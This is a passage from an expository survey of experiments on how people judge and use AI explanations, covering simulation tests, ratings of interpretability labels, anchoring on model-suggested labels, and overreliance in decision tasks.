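2. She puts the examples away and predicts the output for 16 new records. She gets 10 right, or 62.5%.
3. She studies the first 16 records again, now with an explanation of each output. The explanations give schooling a large weight and age almost none.
4. She predicts the outputs for the same 16 new records again, still without explanations for them, and gets 14 right, or 87.5%.

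The effect is 25 percentage points. In the counterfactual test, she might see the record of a 50-year-old with 16 years of schooling, for whom the model's output was "over". The experimenter changes the age to 25 and asks her to predict the new output. At first she says "under", because she thinks age matters. Then she sees the explanation of the original output, which points to schooling, and changes her answer to "over". The model outputs "over" for the changed record, so the explanation has helped.

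In step 3 she also sees the examples again, and this alone might improve her predictions. The size of this effect could be measured with a control group that studies the examples twice without explanations.

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

In the original proposal for forward simulation, people would see an input with its explanation and predict the output. Many explanations make this trivial. LIME, one of the methods Hase and Bansal tested, gives an estimate of the model's output along with its reasons, so a participant could copy the estimate and get nearly everything right without learning anything about the model. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies had used the same items for explaining and for testing. Hase and Bansal used separate items in their forward test, as in the example above. In their counterfactual test, the explanation is about the original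 input, whose output the participant already knows.

An explanation can also reveal the model's output without stating it. If an explanation highlights the word "wonderful" in a film review, most people will guess that the output was "positive", even if they don't know how the model treats other reviews.

Participants can also score well on the counterfactual test by always repeating the original output. If four out of five changes leave the output the same, they will be right 80% of the time. The experimenter can prevent this by using equal numbers of changes that do and do not alter the output.

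Participants can also ignore the model and do its task themselves. If a classifier of film reviews is right 90% of the time, someone who judges every review correctly will agree with it on 90% of them. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced their test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that participants could not score well by always giving the true answer. But this meant that participants saw far more mistakes than a good model normally makes, so their scores do not measure how well they would predict the model in everyday use.

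Participants also had to answer every question. Otherwise, an explanation that applied to only a few inputs would look excellent, because people would answer only the questions about those inputs.

When a language model gives a reason for its own answer, the reason nearly always contains the answer, so asking people to predict that answer would be pointless. The natural alternative is to ask them what the model would answer if the input were changed. For example, a model might call a defendant likely to reoffend because he has three earlier convictions. A reader of this reason would expect a different answer if the file listed no convictions. If the model still answers "likely", the reason has misled her about what the model does. If it answers "unlikely", the reason may not have helped her predict this, since she might have expected it anyway from her own views about convictions. To find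 out, the experimenter needs predictions from people who saw the file and the first answer but not the reason.

### Which explanations helped

Hase and Bansal ran both tests on two models. One classified short film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists the features that mattered most for one output, with a weight for each.
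- Anchor gives a rule, such that inputs which satisfy it very probably get the same output.
- The prototype method shows a typical case that the model treats as most similar to the input.
- The decision boundary method shows a series of small changes that ends in a different output.
- The composite method combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Before they saw any explanations, they predicted 63% of outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for census records. The table shows how much the explanations changed their accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both models.

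| Explanation | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result on average even if no explanation had any effect, so these two need confirmation. Most of the other figures have a margin of error of around 10 points either way, and some combinations of model and explanation were tested with as few as three people. The study therefore cannot rule out that several of the methods help a little, but it makes it unlikely that they all help a lot. The many changes near zero also suggest that a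 second look at the examples had little effect by itself.

The prototype result is also harder to interpret because Hase and Bansal's prototype method is itself a model that produces an explanation along with its output. The other methods can be added to any model. People who saw prototype explanations were therefore predicting a different model from the people who saw LIME's, and the prototype model may have been easier to predict.

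Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual test. The composite explanations were among the best rated but did not clearly improve predictions for either model.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

Researchers often score the faithfulness of explanation methods by formula, and assume that a higher score means people will understand more. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this assumption by making explanations wrong by a known amount. They told 200 online participants that an AI was sorting curves into two classes, but there was no AI, and the researchers had set the rule themselves. Each curve rose and fell at random, with a peak (class A) or valley (class B) added somewhere along it that took up 15% of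 its length. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so it was hard to tell by eye which one determined the class.

The explanation was a coloured highlight over part of the curve. For one group, it lay exactly over the added peak or valley. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways, leaving 85%, 70% or 55% of it in the right place. On both the training and test curves, the highlight showed participants where to look without revealing whether there was a peak or a valley, and its location was unrelated to the class. Participants could not use prior knowledge either, because the curves did not represent anything.

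Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and only the second 20 counted. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Mean accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50%, so the two lower groups had learned very little. Both did significantly worse than the first group. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of almost 15 points. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more, presumably because performance was already close to chance.

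With fully correct highlights, some participants reached high accuracy and others stayed near chance, a split the averages don't show. When only 70% or 55% of the highlights were correct, nobody got more than 75% of their predictions right. Worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

This is good evidence that forward simulation can detect seriously incorrect explanations, at least under such controlled conditions. But a low score does not show that an explanation is wrong, because 28 of the 51 people who had fully correct highlights got fewer than 16 of the 20 test curves right. Some participants may not have known how to use the highlights, since 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured areas, not the curve, when asked for the pattern. The study also had no group without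 highlights, so we cannot tell whether the badly placed ones misled people or just didn't help them.

Baer and colleagues point out that earlier studies with real explanation methods had found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's performance. Those studies used images, which people can often classify without the explanation, and the methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as in correctness. The curves avoid both problems, but they are far simpler than the data real models handle, and real explanations can be wrong in more ways than being shifted to one side.

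In the group with fully correct highlights, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, but only 12 of them named the rule in their written answers. Nine described a different pattern, such as a general trend, and two said they had found no pattern. These 11 people may have learned to link the shape under the highlight with a class without realising that this was the AI's whole rule, or they may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. One open question at the end of a short online study is not enough to tell which.

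In the 85% group, nine of the 17 people who named the rule still got fewer than 16 curves right. Knowing that peaks and valleys matter is not enough if the highlight partly covers the wrong stretch of the curve. A short answer that mentions "peaks" may also have counted as correct even if its writer had only a vague idea of the rule.

Someone who predicts a model's outputs perfectly and names the rule may still not know how the model produces them. In this experiment, the model consisted only of the rule, so there was nothing more to know. But a real network could produce the same outputs by counting upward and downward steps or by comparing the curve with stored examples, and predictions on ordinary curves would not show which one it used. To find out, the experimenter would have to test unusual inputs on which the two mechanisms give different outputs, or change something inside the network,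 as Huang and colleagues did.

Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Their ratings of the explanations, including how well they felt they understood the AI, correlated with their accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlights, and only weakly to moderately. In the 70% group, where average accuracy was barely above chance, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct highlights.

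## Asking people whether a label or explanation is correct

Rating studies, in which people judge how good a label or explanation is, are inexpensive and work for any kind of output. But in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people's ratings were a poor guide to how well they could predict the model. Ratings can also differ from how well people make decisions when given an explanation. The results depend heavily on the exact question and on the evidence raters have.

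Raters may use an agreement scale to show how much they agree with a statement such as "the explanations faithfully describe the image", often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A rubric divides the judgement into parts, each with its own points, which are added up. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two labels for the same latent and picks the better one.

One rater may give a 4 where another gives a 3, so scores on a scale are easiest to compare when the same people rate everything. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem, but the preferred label can still be wrong. For a latent that is active on all units of measurement, raters would choose "weights" over "animals", even though "weights" is too narrow. A rubric shows where a label lost points, though its designer decides how much each part counts.

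### A rubric for latents and neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a rubric to test whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder are easier to interpret than neurons. The Anthropic team studied a very small transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer and 512 neurons, and trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on the neurons' activity. They wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement.

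One of the authors did all the scoring. The paper calls him blinded, which presumably means that he did not know which items were latents and which were neurons. The team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from all of them. The rater also saw which tokens the unit makes the model more likely to write next. He first formed his own interpretation of the unit, then awarded points:

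| What the rater judges | Points |
|---|---|
| His confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the tokens that activate the unit fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether any of those tokens that do not fit have clearly smaller effects than the rest | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for the tokens it makes more likely has no ill-fitting tokens and so cannot get the extra point.

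The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means he could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron represents. His interpretations fitted intervals of strong activation better than those of weak activation.

A 12-point difference is too large to depend on scoring details, and automatic tests in the same paper also favoured the latents. But the blinding may not have been very effective. One neuron in this model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and a rater who has seen a few such mixtures can guess that the next one is a neuron too. The rater was also a team member who had helped write the rubric, and with only one rater there is no way to tell whether other people would agree.

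The total can also be misleading. If the rater interprets a latent as "English text", he could give full marks for confidence, for the activating tokens and for the tokens made more likely, and none for specificity. The total would be 11, although the interpretation is nearly useless. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, a threshold they describe as very subjective.

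The rater was scoring his own interpretation, so the result shows that an expert can find good descriptions for most latents. To test a machine-written label the same way, the experimenter would give the rater that label instead of asking him to form his own interpretation.

### A question without the evidence to answer it

Raters in another study had to judge how a model reached its predictions. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) built a concept bottleneck model. This image classifier scores each image on a list of named concepts, then computes the class from a weighted sum of the scores. Language models wrote the concept names from descriptions of images. The explanation of a prediction is the set of concepts that contributed most to it. For a picture of a lorikeet, one of these concepts was "stunning bird that is full of color".

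In an online survey, 39 volunteers each saw ten images with the model's prediction and the top concepts. They rated three statements from 1 to 5:

- The explanations are visually identifiable features.
- The explanations faithfully describe the image.
- There is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction.

Anyone can judge the first two statements by looking at the picture. The third depends on what the model would have predicted without the concept, and the survey contained no information about that. Volunteers could at most judge whether bright colours are a good reason to call a bird a lorikeet, which is a question about plausibility and has more to do with birds than with the model. The paper's main text describes the third statement as being about the link between explanations and class labels.

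Such ratings can go wrong if, for example, a classifier recognises horse pictures by their copyright tag. Volunteers would probably give the true cause, "copyright tag in the corner", a 1 and "long mane" a 5, even though the model ignores manes. Gong and colleagues made this mismatch less likely because they used only images that the model had classified correctly and had a language model remove concepts beforehand that looked like shortcuts, such as backgrounds. Explanations from the full method scored higher overall than those from a version without the concept filter, as one would expect if volunteers were rating how sensible the concepts sounded.

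A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction from the listed concepts' scores, so the concepts do contribute to it. It's less certain that the score for "full of color" depends on the bird's colours. To give the volunteers evidence for an answer, an experimenter could turn the bird grey and show them how the score and the prediction changed.

### Two ways for a label to be wrong

The question "is this label correct?" combines two things that Huang and colleagues measure separately. Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the label. A label with low precision is too broad, and a label with low recall is too narrow. Many labels are both. Suppose a language model has labelled a latent "weights", and an experimenter runs 1,000 texts through the model:

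| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text mentions a weight | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Text mentions no weight | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Precision is 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60, and recall is 60 ÷ 150 = 0.40. The 40 texts that mention a weight but don't activate the latent use pounds and ounces. The 90 texts that activate it without mentioning a weight contain distances and durations, which activate it weakly. But the ten texts that activate it most strongly all mention kilograms or tons, so a rater who sees only these ten approves the label because it fits them all.

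Sampling from the whole range of activation, as Bricken and colleagues did, would expose the low recall, because the examples would include distances and durations. It would not expose the low precision, because texts with pounds and ounces do not activate the latent and so would not appear even among its weakest activating examples.

Adding a few random texts to those with the strongest activations does little to expose a description that is too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's automatic score for such descriptions used ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The mistake can affect the score only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. A person judging the description from the same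 ten texts would have no better chance of catching the mistake.

The remedy is to search for texts that fit the label and see whether they activate the unit. For each description, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. To measure recall, they collected texts that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether these fit the description. People are well placed to judge whether a text fits a description, since they don't have to guess what the neuron does.

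Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The "weights" label scores 0.48. The 300 high-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 neurons that Huang and colleagues tested averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. Among these 300, descriptions with higher automatic scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

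### Patterns that change with the texts

The choice of texts can mislead raters even when every text they see fits the label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activate single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated.

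To find out how common this is, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences from four collections of text. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. Others contained the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction, which is a random weighted mixture of all the neurons and so has no particular reason to mean anything. The rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

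| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Without that comparison, the gap between 80% for neurons and 14% for random sentences would have seemed like strong evidence that neurons represent concepts. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

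Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotator error, as the 14% for random sentences suggests, but mostly to how BERT represents sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so the sentences that score highest in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. It also keeps the four collections largely apart, so the highest-scoring sentences differ from one collection to the next.

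The Quora questions really did have something in common, so more careful annotators would not have solved the problem. But it would be wrong to conclude from this that the neuron detects questions about songs. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. For a label, this means measuring precision and recall on more than one kind of text.

It is less clear how far the illusion extends to latents. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their transformer's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the team could not find interpretations that made much sense for the others. This suggests that the patterns in their original latents depended on what the model had learned. But the team's judgement was informal, and Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders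 did almost as well as trained ones on an automatic test.

### Similar texts that leave the latent inactive

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably a latent activates on texts similar to its activating examples. The activating examples alone cannot reveal when a latent fails to do this. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 activating examples and had it write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it.

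The term "sensitivity" can cause confusion because in statistics it is usually another name for recall. Tian and colleagues treat the latent as a detector, so a text that should activate the latent but doesn't is a missed case and lowers sensitivity. The same text lowers precision for Huang and colleagues, because they treat the label as the prediction and count the text as a false prediction.

The method does not use a label, because a bad label could make a good latent look unreliable. In early trials, adding machine-written descriptions to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues think some of the descriptions were too general, a fault that shows up as low precision.

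The researchers applied the method to an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to respond to at least half of the texts that resembled their examples, and 23 of these had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The true share may differ, because the researchers had first excluded 79% of the latents they sampled for being active too rarely or for no longer responding when the examples were shortened.

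These figures are meaningful only if the new texts really resemble the old ones, and people checked this. They saw several activating examples and one further text, which they rated "indistinguishable", "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated". They did not know which of three kinds of text it was:

- 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the latent.
- 24 were real activating examples.
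- 16 were texts generated for some other latent.

The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real texts. They rated all the texts for other latents as weakly related or unrelated, so they were not approving everything. This question is much better than the one about causes, because the raters could see all the texts and the experimenters knew how the control items should be rated.

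Texts that people cannot tell apart may still differ in a way that affects whether the latent activates. The latent might respond to a narrower pattern that nobody noticed in the examples, in which case it is reliable and people have misread it. Another possible cause is absorption, where a general latent, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive because a more specific one, such as one for algebra, activates instead. In either case, the label a reader would naturally choose is too broad.

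Some recent methods use near misses to write the label. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to cartons. If many of the cartons have cats in them, the neuron may get the label "cat", and a rater who sees only the images that activate it most strongly would find a cat in each. The method therefore also collects near misses, which are similar images that activate the neuron only weakly, and gives both sets to the model that writes the label. Human raters could use the same two sets, since a few near misses showing cats without cartons would show them that "cat" is wrong.

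*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) tests labels for a neuron while searching for them. A language model proposes a label, an image generator draws pictures of it, and the program measures how strongly the neuron responds before the language model tries again. One neuron's early labels included "pool table", and its final label was "weightlifting". The search rewards labels whose pictures activate the neuron, so it does not check whether a label covers everything else that activates it. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that if a neuron has several meanings, the search may find only one.

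Both methods rely mainly on automatic scores, many of which use generated pictures. A picture can also fail to show what the label describes, especially if the label is abstract. The score then reflects the generator's mistake. People can spot these failures by comparing the pictures with the label, much as the raters did with the generated texts.

### Reviewing labels that a model suggests

People also review labels that a language model has given to data, such as themes in interviews. Their approval is weak evidence that a label is correct if seeing the label changed their minds. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 online workers.

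In the main experiment, the workers labelled 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccination. They could choose from 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal", and five people labelled each quote. One group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen, shown as a list of "suggested tags", as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as highlights on the answer options. A label counted as the group's answer if at least three of the five people chose it.

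| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least 4 of 5 people chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all 5 people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 scores use each group's answers as the reference answers. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score improved only because people's answers changed. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its suggestions as a plain list. The suggestions also changed what a social scientist would conclude from the data. Workers who saw no suggestions judged that "Basing decisions on data" applied to four quotes, while those who saw the plain list judged that it applied to 19.

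Workers took 54 seconds per quote on average without GPT-4's suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them. Those with suggestions also answered an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain part of the difference. They were more confident in their answers than the other workers. They failed simple check questions about as often, so they were still reading the quotes.

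Higher agreement with GPT-4 does not necessarily mean worse labels. With 20 options, people may overlook some that fit, and a suggestion could remind them. They may also have anchored on the suggestions, favoring the first plausible answer they saw. An experimenter could separate these effects by including some deliberately wrong suggestions and counting how many people accept them. Schroeder and colleagues did not include such a condition.

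Even if the suggestions did help, the resulting labels are unsuitable as reference answers for the same model. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted workers, so the two models may interpret some labels in a similar way that differs from people's. When people adopt a model's suggestions, any such difference disappears from the data. People who saw the same suggestions also no longer answer independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that their answers are right.

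The participants were online workers doing a subjective task, and experts might resist suggestions better. But in an earlier experiment that Schroeder and colleagues cite, analysts who saw a language model's topics also listed different topics than analysts who did not.

A simple precaution is to have people label each item before they see the model's label and again afterward, and to record both answers. The first answers can serve as reference answers for the model, and the changes show how often people switch to its label. This takes more time than reviewing suggestions, and the first answers will include careless mistakes. Other people could settle the cases where the first answer and the model's label differ, without being told which is which.

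The same precaution would suit labels for latents. A rater who sees the label "weights" above a page of examples will probably look for weights, and may not notice that the examples contain only kilograms and tons. If she first writes her own label, as the rater at Anthropic did, she might write "metric weights". The experimenter could then test whether the latent activates on texts with pounds and ounces, which fit "weights" but not "metric weights".

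## Using explanations to make decisions

Schroeder and colleagues found that people adopted GPT-4's labels, but without independent answers to compare them with, the researchers could not tell whether this improved the labels. In a decision test, the experimenter scores each participant's decision, such as whether a review is positive, against an independent reference answer. Some participants decide alone, some also see the model's answer, and some see the answer with an explanation. The experimenter needs to compare the last two groups, because any gain over people who decide alone could come from the answer itself.

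### Averages and appropriate reliance

Reliance means acting on a model's output. On the usual definition, it is appropriate when people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other, so experimenters split accuracy by whether the model was right. If *a* is the share of cases in which it was right, then

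overall accuracy = *a* × accuracy when the model is right + (1 − *a*) × accuracy when it is wrong

Suppose people judge whether 100 loan applicants will repay, and the model's prediction is right for 80 of them. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gets the case right. Explanations make people readier to accept any prediction:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
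|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 78 |

The average is the same, but people with explanations accept four more wrong predictions, which is a loss if a bad loan costs more than a missed good one. The average also depends on how many errors the experimenter includes. If people accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the table, explanations would raise accuracy by 2.5 points with a model that is right 90% of the time and lower it by 5 points with one that is right 60% of the time.

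*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the model's output turns out to be correct. Suppose a model predicts that two loan applicants with identical files will both repay, but one defaults. Under this definition, accepting the prediction was appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer a strategy-graded definition, under which people should accept the output whenever they can expect the model to be more accurate than they are.

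People can also have perfect outcome-graded reliance and still decide badly. In another example from Fok and Weld, Avery classifies 80% of images correctly alone and Blake 50%. Their model is right only 10% of the time, but both accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. Avery then gets 82% correct and Blake 55%. Fok and Weld therefore recommend overall accuracy as the main measure. The loan example is a reason to report the split as well. Strategy-graded reliance is harder to score, because the experimenter has to estimate how well the person and the model would each do on the case at hand.

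### Explanations compared with a confidence score

In many early studies the model was much more accurate than its users. In one, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. People may have improved simply by following the more accurate model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) collects results like this one and reports experiments in which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

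The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each condition. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the text that best supported the answer. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers.

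On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting that answer reached 88%. In all three tasks, people working with the model were more accurate than people or the model alone, but adding explanations never significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the loan example.

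For book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes unaided and learned to rely on the model less. Participants got feedback after every answer, which may have helped them learn this. But the model was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews in each set, so a few unusual reviews could also explain the difference.

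Highlights chosen by a researcher worked no better as explanations than automatic ones. Adding the case for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure did not help either. On the logic questions, 63% of people who saw these explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence score. The two groups were about equally accurate, so the explanations would have looked successful if people had only been asked to rate them.

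### Preferences that reversed

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with real decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's answers to questions such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

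In the simplified task, 183 people learned the true fat content and used the explanation to predict the AI's answer, a form of forward simulation. Most (62%) preferred the AI that showed photographs. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 63% of those who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the ingredient lists.

These people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers and 74% with answers and explanations. So here explanations did help, although the groups without them had only 18 and 19 members. The two kinds of explanation differed mainly when the AI was wrong:

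| Accuracy of people's own decisions | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 78% | 81% |
| AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

Weighted by how often the AI was right, these figures come to 74% and 73%, so overall accuracy shows almost none of the difference. The simplified task didn't show it either, because people predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both kinds of explanation (64%). When making decisions, people preferred the kind that left them more likely to be misled by the AI's mistakes.

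Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. People who have to predict the AI must study its explanation, whereas people with a decision to make can skip it. When 11 other people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as in the simplified task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention. That group was very small, and the two main experiments also differed in pay and participants, but the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results. A good score in a prediction test is therefore evidence that people can learn from an explanation when they study it, but it doesn't show whether they will study it when they have something else to do.

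### The effort of checking

If people skip explanations because reading them is hard work, easier ones should reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit from four, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

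Five experiments with 731 online participants varied the costs and benefits of checking:

- In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large ones, which are tedious to solve alone, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.
- A path written out as "left, up, right" and so on led to more overreliance than a drawn one, and helped no more than having no explanation.
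- When the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version.
- A bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent per correct maze reduced overreliance.
- People put a higher money value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation easier to follow.

These experiments also help to explain why so many others find no effect. The drawn path that worked in large mazes did nothing in small ones, so a null result can come from the task. A written path with the same information failed in the same large mazes, so a null result can also come from the interface. If the path had stopped at random places, the explanation itself would have been at fault, and changing the maze or layout would not have helped. An experiment that tests one explanation in one layout on one task cannot show which of these caused a null result.

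The mazes are an unusually favourable case, because the explanation for every wrong suggestion contained a visible error. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed them this way so that poor explanations would not confuse the results. A real model can be wrong and still give an explanation with no visible error.

### Answers that become cheaper to verify

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps if it makes checking a model's answer less work than finding the answer. Someone who receives an answer can accept it, ignore it and do the work themselves, or check it. The first two options cannot make the person and model together more accurate than the better of the two alone. Checking can, because the person keeps the right answers and works out only the rest.

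The drawn path lets a reader check a model's solution to a maze. Similarly, if a model's answer to a factual question is that Einstein was born in Ulm, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source lets the reader confirm it in seconds. Highlighting is little use for deciding whether a film review is positive, because praise near the beginning doesn't rule out a scathing last paragraph. The reader still has to read the whole review.

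Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Fok and Weld hold that an explanation can help with a decision without being faithful. A path through a maze would be just as easy to check if someone drew it after the AI had chosen the exit. The full list of weights in a large linear model, by contrast, is perfectly faithful but nearly impossible to use. Fok and Weld apply this argument only to single decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may be better for debugging a model.

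Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three cases, people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were public, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they classed the arguments for the logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' study as not allowing verification, although a careful reader can surely check some arguments.

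The maze experiments are stronger evidence because they directly varied the effort needed to check an answer. The food study fits the argument if verification is a matter of degree, as Fok and Weld say it is. Four photographs do not prove how much fat is on a plate, but when the AI has mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, people can see the mistake by comparing the pictures of fries with the picture of churros. To turn the argument into a prediction, an experimenter would have to measure how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation before running the decision test.

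### Longer explanations from language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested what people infer from such explanations. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

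The researchers used a score called AUC to measure how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that did not reach the reader.

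In a second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) made people more confident than short ones (34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help people spot mistakes, as AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

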